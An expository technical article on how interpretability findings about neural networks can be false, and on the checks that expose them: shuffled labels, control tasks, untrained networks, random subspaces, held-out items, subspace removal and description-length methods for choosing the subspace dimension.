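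- They removed the plane from the activations, and the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% normally. Removing random planes gave 99.12%, with a margin of 0.13 points.

The removal result is the weakest of the three. The drop is slightly larger than for random planes, and language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The result therefore shows that the model hardly needs the plane, but doesn't rule out that the model uses it. The result for other numbers is harder to dismiss, because the same procedure confirms hypotheses that are certainly false. The model may still represent the carry somewhere else or in a nonlinear form.

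"Unrelated" is also harder to define for addition than for gender and verbs. Sutter and colleagues have no general definition of when two directions operate independently in a network. They offer sufficient conditions, such as the two concepts being unrelated in the training data. But a carry and the tens digit are related, so the case for addition rests on the experiments.

In all of these tasks, the map swaps a single coordinate. A small k limits how much the swap copies, but not how many pairs of directions the search can connect. If a wide layer has 50 properties that a linear probe can read and 20 outputs that some direction can steer, there are 1,000 possible pairs, and the network may use only a few dozen of them. Not every pair will meet the conditions of the theorem, but reducing k can't remove the ones that do.

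### States the network never reaches

In the two-coordinate example, normal inputs produce only (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the network never reaches the patched activation (0, 1) by itself. Grant and colleagues call such activations divergent representations and show that they are hard to avoid.

Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any shape, some swap will land outside it if a researcher tries enough of them. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates, because only such a box contains every combination of natural values.

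They also measured the effect for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. For each, they calculated the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that would turn one cloud of points into another. In every case, the distance between natural and altered activations was larger than the distance between two samples of natural ones.

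A result can still be valid when the swap moves activations outside their natural range. The change may lie entirely in directions that don't affect the next layer's computation, or it may alter only the size of a coordinate when later layers depend only on its sign. Whether the divergence matters also depends on the claim, because a change that has no effect on the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, which would undermine a claim about that layer.

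In the harmful cases, the new state activates a hidden pathway, which may falsely confirm the hypothesis or change the network's behaviour in ways that the test doesn't measure. To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises divergence between patched and natural activations. In the Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. A version that constrained only the directions that matter for the hypothesis improved results on unfamiliar inputs, but only in artificial tasks.

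Keeping interventions close to natural activations would not rule out parasite features. The steering direction for verb number is active whenever a sentence has a plural subject, so a swap based on gender can produce a state that looks natural but that the network would usually reach only from a different sentence.

### Why a trained swap can beat the whole state

The learned direction in GPT-2's residual stream reduced the model's preference by 140.7%, while replacing the entire residual stream reduced it by 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such gaps usually come from the training objective, rather than from the direction isolating the variable while the whole state also carries information that works against it.

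Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which gives the change in the output per unit change in each coordinate. For small changes, replacing the whole state changes the output by w·Δ, and a swap along a direction u of length 1 changes it by (w·u)(u·Δ). These effects sum to w·Δ over any complete set of perpendicular directions. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions' combined effect is in the opposite direction.

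Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Replacing the whole state changes the output by 1, and so does swapping along the first coordinate, the only one that differs between the inputs. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5°, changes the output by 1.207, the most of any direction, and swapping along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The 22.5° direction has a larger effect than the direction along which the variable changes because it also moves the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. With w = (0, 1), replacing the whole state has no effect, but swapping along the diagonal changes the output by 0.5, which is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

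If all the pairs share one output direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole state's effect, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between that output direction and the average change in the activation. The multiple is 1 at 0° and 1.5 at 60°. In the models that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied, the median angle just before the output was 79.7°, which gives a multiple of about 3.3.

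DAS goes most of the way to this maximum. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, even after the swap has matched the effect of replacing the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions on 90 tasks in 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction clearly could, with model medians of 1.64 to 3.00 times the effect. When they changed only the loss, to a squared error with the effect of replacing the input as its target, the trained direction's effect was typically within 3% of that target.

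They also tested whether the learned direction has a larger effect because it isolates the variable better. In one benchmark, the paired sentences for subject-verb agreement differ in both the noun and its grammatical number, so the different noun might weaken the effect of the whole state. On new pairs that differed only in number, DAS still had a larger effect than the whole state in all 84 cases, by about as much as before. Neither testing on held-out examples nor raising k from 1 to as much as 64 generally removed the excess.

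Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS swaps with whole-state swaps inside six small models, at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence position. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output even though replacing the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input, but one in ten exceeded 43%.

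Much of the excess depended on changes in attention. A learned direction can make later tokens attend to a position that would otherwise receive little attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, 58% of the total excess disappeared, but the whole-state swaps kept 90% of their effect.

The possible excess also grew with model size. Across three sizes each of Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama, the largest effect a single direction could have, relative to replacing the input, rose by a median of 24% to 41%, depending on the task, from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models are deeper as well as wider, so this doesn't isolate the effect of width.

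You can't tell from the size of an effect alone whether a direction is genuine. In the three-neuron network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole hidden layer, so there is no excess. The direction in GPT-2's residual stream does produce an excess, yet Makelov and colleagues have good independent evidence that later heads read it.

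## Run the checks that expose each kind of false finding

Even a high score may come from an accidental fit to the sample, from a map that computes the variable itself, or from a route that the network does not use. To test for these problems, a researcher can repeat the procedure where the claimed structure is missing, or where a false result should break down. No single check exposes all three. It makes sense to run the six checks below in order, because a map that fits shuffled labels as well as the real ones needs no further investigation.

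### 1. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search

The researcher shuffles the labels among the examples, repeats everything that led to the reported score, and records the best result. That includes the choice of layer, token position, subspace dimension k and random seed. The activations and the number of examples with each label stay the same, and only the link between them becomes random. After K repetitions, of which b scored at least as high as the real search, the p-value is

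p = (1 + b) / (K + 1).

The added 1 stands for the real labelling. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is equivalent to one more shuffle, so its score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. With K = 99, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and three higher scores among the shuffles give 0.04. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this formula and notes that it is valid for any K. Twenty shuffles can give a p-value below 0.05, although a small K makes real effects easier to miss.

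Shuffling only at the winning setting makes the p-value far too small. Suppose a researcher tries 720 independent settings, none of which finds real structure, and compares the best score with 99 shuffled scores from that one setting. The best score will beat all 99 about 88% of the time, giving p = 0.01. If each shuffle repeats all 720 fits and keeps the best score, this happens only 1% of the time.

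The full version takes 71,280 fits, which is realistic for linear probes but rarely for distributed alignment search (DAS) on a large model. An option that needs fewer fits is to choose the setting on one part of the data, then fit and test only that setting on another part, with real and shuffled labels.

If a label belongs to a word, the shuffle must give every occurrence of that word the same new label. For DAS, the researcher shuffles the predicted answers among the input pairs, as in the BERT replication, and trains each search on shuffled answers for as long as the real search.

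Shuffling the labels exposes only accidental fits. Real labels usually depend on the input, so a map that computes them from the input will easily score higher on real labels than on shuffled ones.

### 2. Give the map an arbitrary task

A control task measures how much a map can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, with probabilities roughly matching how often each tag occurs in real text. Every occurrence of "dog" had the same arbitrary tag. They kept the sentences, activations and probe the same.

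On the control task, a probe can do well on new sentences only by recognising words and recalling the tags it memorised in training. Its accuracy can't exceed the share of test tokens whose words appeared in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
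| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, k = 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural network can also memorise nearly any labelling of the vocabulary. Restricting the linear probe to ten directions lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points on parts of speech and 7.2 points on the control task. A small k limits the probe here because its 45 outputs have to share the same ten directions. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, did not reliably help and sometimes lowered selectivity.

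In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigned each word one rule: point to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task. Without dropout, the simpler bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6. The paper's text reports 16.7 for this probe, but its table shows that this figure required dropout.

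Control tasks can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage comes from word identity, which is easier to read there. They also placed an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. A linear probe on that network reached 96.3% accuracy, close to the second layer's result, but its control accuracy was about ten points higher than the second layer's.

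Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built one by giving each word a random part of speech, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a standard baseline. The survey says high selectivity means that the representation encodes the property. That is too strong if "encodes" means that the network learned the property, because the untrained recurrent network had a selectivity of 20.6.

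### Control tasks for interventions

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) adapted the control task to interventions. They compared ways of finding a single direction (k = 1) on 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia models. In one task, replacing the base input's value along the direction with the source input's value should change the next word from "he" to "she". They measured the effect as the increase in the log odds of the source's word over the base's word.

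The control task keeps the same two groups of sentences but replaces "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give". A language model has no reason to choose between "dog" and "give" according to someone's gender, so a method that makes it do so has created the connection itself. Selectivity is again the real effect minus the control effect.

| Model parameters | DAS, effect | Linear probe, effect | DAS, selectivity | Linear probe, selectivity |
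|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS had by far the largest effects, but from 160 million parameters upward it was less selective than the probe. Arora and colleagues measured selectivity in each layer as the largest difference between the real and control effects at any position. In the billion-parameter model, the real effect at the positions where DAS worked best averaged 10.74, and the largest difference averaged 3.34. The control effect at those positions must therefore average at least 10.74 − 3.34 = 7.4. This means DAS affected the model's choice between "dog" and "give" more than two thirds as strongly as its choice between the real words.

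Selectivity made up 47% of the DAS effect in the smallest model and 25% in the largest. A search for one direction may therefore find more arbitrary connections in larger models, though those models are deeper as well as wider.

The comparison penalizes DAS more than the probe. A probe learns only from the division into two groups, which is the same in both tasks, so it finds the same direction each time and cannot learn "dog" and "give". DAS trains on the output words, and Arora and colleagues conclude that this explains much of its advantage.

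Low selectivity shows that the same search would also have confirmed a false hypothesis, but it does not prove that the direction for "he" and "she" is false, because DAS learns a different direction for the control task. A control task for interventions can therefore reveal the risk of unused routes, which a control task for probes cannot. The test in which a carry adds 7 instead of 10 works the same way, but is stricter because its false hypothesis closely resembles the real one.

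### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. Many words have different parts of speech in different sentences. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb. A control task removes this ambiguity, so a lookup table solves it as well as anything can. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours those that memorise poorly, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorising.

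Their deeper objection is that there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that contains the answer. They define the goal of probing as measuring mutual information, the number of bits by which the activation reduces uncertainty about the tag. Any probe gives a lower bound on it, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available.

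Pimentel and colleagues also argue that if every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They conclude that researchers could then use a perfect probe to learn about the language but not about the network.

They propose comparing representations instead of tasks. The gain is the information that a probe extracts from the activations minus what it extracts from a simpler representation, such as a fixed vector for each word. In English, uncertainty about the part of speech is 3.61 bits. It falls to 0.39 bits given fixed word vectors and to 0.23 bits given BERT's activations, so the gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. The gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. In some others the estimate was negative, which shows how much these estimates depend on training the probes well, because the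 true gain cannot be negative.

People who fit a learned map usually want to know whether the network has made the answer easy to read, not only whether it is recoverable. The argument about information is sound, but an unlimited probe can't show ease of reading. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that ease of extraction matters and leave its definition to future work. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) defines it by the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe makes the message longer, so researchers don't need to tune the probe for selectivity.

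Another objection is that control accuracy depends on how well the activations preserve word identity, as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, control accuracy was higher on an untrained network than on the trained layers, perhaps because the untrained network kept the trained word embeddings. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on one representation than for comparing representations.

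The choice between selectivity and gain may matter less in practice than whether probes are scored by accuracy or by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two criteria have very similar errors when both use cross-entropy. When one used accuracy and the other cross-entropy, their rankings of probes correlated at only 0.09 to 0.16 across three languages. But switching from accuracy to cross-entropy within a single criterion changed the rankings about as much, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.18.

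### 3. Run the same search on an untrained network

This check replaces the trained weights with random ones and keeps the architecture, inputs, labels and search the same. Repeating the search on K random copies of the network gives a p-value, using the same formula as for shuffled labels. This is the most direct way to check whether a map computes the variable itself, because an untrained network passes on much of its input but hasn't learned the task.

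*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists milder alternatives, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint. It also suggests randomly rotating the activations. This can test a claim about individual neurons, but not an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's learned weights rotate to match and its score stays the same.

A trained network can pass this check too easily if the untrained network's activations barely vary. A fixed penalty on large probe weights then lowers the untrained network's score. This happened with DINOv3 until the researchers tuned the penalty separately.

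If activations vary too little between inputs, swapping them cannot change the network's answer, which may be why DAS found nothing in the random BERT. Suppose an untrained network scores "yes" 3 points above "no" on every input, and moving the activation by one unit changes this gap by at most 1 point. If the base and source activations are 2 units apart, a swap can change the gap by at most 2 points, so the answer remains "yes".

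Before relying on this check, a researcher should compare the distance between activations with the distance needed to change the answer. It helps to balance the network's two answers and to measure log odds, which can shift even when the answer stays the same. Using log odds, Arora and colleagues found that DAS had an effect at every training checkpoint of a billion-parameter Pythia model, including the one from before training began.

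Even a well-designed version of this check will miss many unused routes. For example, the direction that controls verb number exists only because the model has learned grammar, so a search of an untrained network won't find it.

### 4. Compare with random subspaces and the whole state

Swapping a random subspace of the same dimension k shows how much a swap of that size achieves without any search. The layer and input pairs also stay fixed, so only the orientation of the subspace is random.

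*One mechanism for many mental spaces* used this check on prompts such as one where a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. The goal was to make the language model Qwen2.5-3B give the colour from the painting. A random direction succeeded in 58.3% of cases, and so did the difference between the average activations for the two contexts. DAS reached 88.3% with one direction, 96.7% with two and 100% with four. Without the random baseline, the difference in averages would have looked like a partial success.

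The paper attributes the 58.3% to leakage from the source. But on average, a random direction contains only 1/d of the squared difference between two activations, so the model may often have given that colour without any swap. A run with k = 0, which swaps nothing, would measure how often this happens.

Comparing a chosen direction with one random direction is not enough. When the researchers added a vector to the activations instead of swapping, their chosen direction changed the answer in 48% of cases. Three random directions at a single layer gave results from 2% to 57%, so a single draw could have made the chosen direction look excellent or useless. The chosen direction was unremarkable against 20 random directions, which ranged from 16% to 58%. The researchers had picked the best strength for each random direction, as they had for the chosen one.

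Random subspaces are also a weak baseline because activations vary mostly along a few directions, and a random subspace captures little of that variation. The k directions along which activations vary most are a stronger baseline, because they copy far more of the source and still need no labels.

Whole-state patching is the other reference point. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports it beside DAS. The table gives each method's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at its best layer.

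| Variable | Model | DAS | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a science question | Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 100% |
| Position of the answer in the list | Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 72% |
| Continent of a city | Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 62% |
| Carry in addition | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 45% |
| Carry in addition | Gemma-2-2B | 35% | 35% |

The 99% in the first row is weak evidence for a particular subspace, because copying the whole state works just as well. For the position and the continent, DAS had to move one property and leave others unchanged, so its lead over copying the whole state is stronger evidence. For the carry in Gemma, the search added nothing. Mueller and colleagues describe that result as chance level and see only faint signs of success in Llama.

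If the hypothesis predicts the source's own answer, it is suspicious when swapping only the learned subspace works better than swapping the whole state, as happened with the direction in GPT-2's MLP. Neither reference corrects for the search itself, so shuffled labels and new data are still needed to detect accidental fits.

### 5. Test on new words, names and templates

Examples in an ordinary held-out set usually share the training set's regularities. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 visual concepts, such as horses, in an image network, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without for each probe. All 148 probes separated their training images perfectly, as expected when there are far more coordinates than examples.

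For each concept, the researchers then collected images that the probe had wrongly marked as containing it. They trained a second probe to recognise those images, so the second probe for horses, for example, was trained without any images of horses. On new images, the second probes detected the concepts with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the original accuracy came from features that accompany the concept, such as a typical background. That is plausible, but the experiment overstates how much. The first probe chose the training images for the second, so the second partly learns what the first had learned, including anything about horses themselves. The result still shows that a probe can reach 74% accuracy on held-out images without training on any examples of the concept.

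A better split holds out whatever the map might have memorised. The network and the learned map stay fixed, and the test uses words, names or sentence patterns that never occurred in training. In the MIB benchmark, the private test set for indirect object identification contains only names and objects absent from the public data. Testing on new names also revealed memorisation in the flexible maps that had scored 100% on an untrained Pythia model.

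Varying the template wording can help show how much a probe's accuracy depends on it. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a probe read the colour in a painting, dream or other context with 89% to 95% accuracy when each context had one fixed wording. With four wordings per context, accuracy fell to between 69% and 84%, still far above the 25% to 27% for shuffled labels.

In a test of more distant transfer in the same paper, a subspace trained on sentences about the past also controlled sentences about the future in 81% to 90% of cases across three models, compared with 27% to 33% for random subspaces. An accidental fit or a list of memorised items would be unlikely to transfer that far.

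A map that has learned a general rule can still pass a test on new items, as in the equality task. Testing on new items also fails to expose routes the model doesn't use, as with the direction in GPT-2's MLP.

### 6. Remove the subspace

If the network relies on a subspace, removing it should damage the behaviour. To remove it, the researcher replaces the activation h with h − P(h − μ), where P is the projection onto the subspace and μ is the average activation over many inputs. This sets the component in the subspace to its average. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension gives a baseline for how much damage to expect from removing any subspace of that size.

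If removing the subspace changes nothing, the network did not need it. This result was part of the evidence against the carry feature in Llama. But the network may still use a subspace it does not need. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input bit, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting just one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still copies the input. An interchange intervention does reveal A's influence, because copying A's value from a run with input 1 into a run with input 0 changes the output to 1.

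Removing a direction can also damage a network that never used it. Take the three-neuron network that copies a number, with hidden values (x, 0, x), and assume for simplicity that the average value along its misleading direction is zero. Removing that direction changes the hidden values to (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output becomes 2 × (−x/2) + x = 0 and the network stops copying. Like the swap, the removal pushes variation from the disconnected neuron into the dormant one. Removing both neurons entirely leaves the output at x, so a researcher should also remove the direction that varies and the direction that steers together, instead of only their mixture.

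### Treating explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. Besides significance tests, the Dead Salmons paper proposes treating an interpretability explanation as an estimate inferred from limited data. That estimate can be uncertain, biased or one of several equally good answers.

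Under this proposal, a researcher states which questions the explanation must answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure the error in an answer. The best explanation is the admissible one with the lowest average error. IIA fits this scheme, with interchange interventions as the questions, the possible alignments as the admissible explanations, and 1 − IIA as the average error. The researcher then reports the remaining error, its uncertainty, and the null models that the explanation outperforms.

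The proposal is most useful for testing identifiability, meaning whether only one explanation has the lowest error. In the example with A and B, three explanations reproduce the network's outputs perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't settle the choice, because A and B are interchangeable. Adding interventions on each unit leaves only the explanation with both. In general, when some explanation answers every question perfectly, further questions can reduce the number that do but never increase it. Until only one remains, the researcher should report all of them.

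The proposal does not stop researchers from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation. The paper acknowledges this and recommends only that they disclose the choice. The proposal also does not provide the interventions needed to separate rival explanations in a large network. The six checks rule out particular alternatives, but an explanation that passes all six may still have a rival that would also pass.

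### Which check exposes which false finding

| Check | Accidental fit | Map computes the variable | Unused route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, whole search repeated | Yes | No | No |
| Control task for a probe | Partly | Yes, if the map memorises items | No |
| Control task for an intervention | Partly | Partly | Yes, as a warning about the method |
| Untrained network | Yes, if its activations vary enough | Yes, if its activations vary enough | Rarely |
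| Random subspaces of equal k | No, only the effect of swap size | No | No |
| Whole-state patching | No | No | Sometimes, if the whole state has no effect |
| New words, names or templates | Yes | Yes, unless the map has learned a general rule | No |
| Removal of the subspace | Partly | Sometimes | Sometimes, but it can also confirm a false route |

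## Choose the dimension and report the result

The six checks apply to a subspace whose dimension k the researcher has already chosen. If k is too large, the search has more freedom and the intervention copies more of the source into the base. If k is too small, the subspace may miss part of a structure that exists only in several dimensions at once.

### Why the smallest k is not always right

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that language models place the days of the week around a circle, in calendar order. Suppose Monday lies at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1, and each later day lies 51.4 degrees further round, which puts Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). If the base has Monday and the source has Wednesday, replacing only the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (−0.22, 0), which is near the centre, in the direction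 halfway between Thursday and Friday. Replacing both coordinates gives Wednesday exactly. No other single direction in the plane would be enough either, because each contains exactly half of the variance between days.

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. If latitude and longitude are independent, a researcher could study each separately with k = 1. On a circle, knowing the first coordinate narrows the second to two values, so a researcher would study them together with k = 2.

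The calendar order is good evidence that the circle is real. Seven points can lie around a centre in 360 orders, not counting rotations and reflections. In a plane chosen without using the names of the days, calendar order therefore has a 1 in 360 chance of appearing by accident, or about 1 in 90 if the researcher looks at four planes.

A fitted circle is weaker evidence. For their interventions, Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to five main directions, then fitted a linear map from those directions to a circle. The average activations for the seven days span at most six dimensions around their mean, so five directions can explain up to five sixths of the circle's variance, on average, even if the days are placed around it in random order.

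The interventions used questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?" The researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane is therefore enough when the rest of the activation holds no conflicting information about the day. An ordinary swap with k = 2 might shift the answer less, because it leaves any information about the base's day outside the plane in place.

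Even when k = 2 is right, not every point in the plane has a meaning. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's layer 2 activations around the weekday circle in equal steps. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early" shift a day towards its neighbour, which suggested that the circle also stores the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and that "very rainy" had a similar effect. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train departure time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

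The number of values the hypothesized variable can take suggests how far to extend the search over k. A variable with m values has m average activations, which span at most m − 1 dimensions around their mean. That is one dimension for a yes-or-no variable and six for the days of the week. If the score keeps rising far beyond m − 1, the extra directions probably encode something else, such as the identity of individual words.

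### Measure how long it takes to describe the labels

One proposed complexity measure for probes uses the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarises the principle as the idea that the shortest description of the data gives the best explanation.

Voita and Titov applied it to probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and both can train a probe to help:

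1. Alice divides the examples into blocks. The first contains 0.1% of them, and later blocks bring the total to 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100%.
2. She sends the first block's labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
3. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, with the same random seed, on all the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses the probe's predictions to send the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label with a probability of one half costs one bit, and a nearly certain label costs almost nothing.
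5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end and add up the bits.

Voita and Titov call this the online code. An overly flexible probe lengthens the message because it predicts badly when trained on few examples. Their second method, the variational code, includes the probe's weights in the message, so weights that need more precision make it longer.

They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, which replaces the real tags with arbitrary ones. On ELMo's lowest layer, which stores one fixed vector per word, a large probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The online code, however, needed 302 kilobits for the arbitrary tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the arbitrary tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational code also removed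 unneeded units from the probe's two hidden layers, which started with 1,000 each. This left 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the arbitrary ones.

Code length also separated the trained ELMo from a version with random weights above the word vectors. For parts of speech on the first of these layers, accuracy was 97.8% with training and 95.7% without, while the online code length was 192 kilobits with training and 294 without. Coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, was an exception on the second layer, where the variational code was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one.

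A researcher can choose k by computing the code length at each value and taking the shortest. This gives strong protection against accidental fits. If the labels are independent coin flips, the probability that a code saves at least m bits, compared with one bit per label, is at most 2⁻ᵐ. The chance of saving 20 bits or more is therefore below one in a million, whatever d and k are. Choosing the best of 720 settings requires adding log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits, to the length of the winning code.

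The protection does not cover arbitrary labels that stay the same for each word. ELMo's control tags would take about 5,100 kilobits to send without a probe, but the probe shortened the message by a factor of 17. A researcher still has to compare the code for the real labels with the code for a control task.

### Plot accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that the length of a code that includes a probe's weights depends on which weights the researcher assumes in advance to be likely. They recommend reporting accuracy and complexity separately. The researcher trains many probes on the same activations, from simple to complex, and measures the accuracy and complexity of each. The researcher then discards any probe if another is both simpler and more accurate. The remaining probes form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy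 available at each level of complexity.

One measure of a linear probe's complexity is the rank of its weight matrix, which is the subspace dimension k. To compare different kinds of probe, Pimentel and colleagues train each design on shuffled labels and measure how many of those labels it memorises.

In their curves, a representation that records only which word occurs predicted parts of speech better than BERT did when the probes were very simple. A simple probe can't use much more than word identity, and a dictionary built from the training labels gets 86% of English words right. Always preferring the smallest k can therefore favour representations that stay close to the input. On the harder task of recovering a sentence's whole grammatical tree, the area under the English curve was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fixed word vectors. In Marathi, the fixed vectors scored slightly higher, at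 0.27 against 0.25.

Description-length probes are still in use. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both include one. Their descriptions are nearly identical, so they may report the same work.

Two DAS papers from 2026 compare scores across several values of k. Cho and colleagues also checked how much choosing the layer and dimension had inflated their probe scores. They repeated the choice within each training set and scored the result on questions not used to make it. The scores changed by only 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 for GPT-2 Large.

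Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied how language models answer questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Their hypothesis has two variables, the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, while one rival has four. With 1,024 dimensions, each variable gets 512 under their hypothesis but 256 under the rival, so they also tested the rival with 2,048, and it still scored lower. On matched input pairs, their hypothesis had an IIA of 0.89, and three rivals scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

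The rivals are a better baseline than the paper's two other controls, random rotations and exchanged source inputs, because Sasaki and colleagues trained a new rotation for each rival but not for these controls. Both controls scored close to 0.5.

### Keep the dimensions that two samples share

Statisticians face a similar choice when they reduce data to its main directions of variation. Chandak and Yun (2026), in *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection*, choose the number of directions by comparing two random halves of the examples. They find the D directions of greatest variance in each half, where D is a generous upper limit such as 20. Real directions should appear in both halves, unlike those that come from noise.

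For each direction from the second half, Chandak and Yun calculate the fraction of its squared length that lies in the D-dimensional subspace from the first half. In pure noise with d coordinates, this overlap averages D/d, or 2% for D = 20 and d = 1,000. The method then chooses k, the number of leading directions to keep, by weighing their overlap against a fixed penalty per dimension. Chandak and Yun set the penalty so that Gaussian noise gives a k above zero only about 0.5% of the time. With these values of D and d, the method chooses a k above zero only if the average overlap for some number of leading directions exceeds 4%.

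The method was tested on pure noise with 1,000 examples and 1,000 coordinates, so the correct answer is always k = 0. The table shows how often this method and three others found at least one dimension. The other three use all the data at once.

| Noise | Split halves | BEMA0 | Gavish–Donoho | DDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 10.4% |
| One entry in 10,000 scaled up 10 times | 1.0% | 6.7% | 0% | 8.8% |
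| One entry in 10,000 scaled up 20 times | 3.8% | 100% | 50.6% | 5.7% |
| One entry in 10,000 scaled up 30 times | 8.2% | 100% | 100% | 6.3% |

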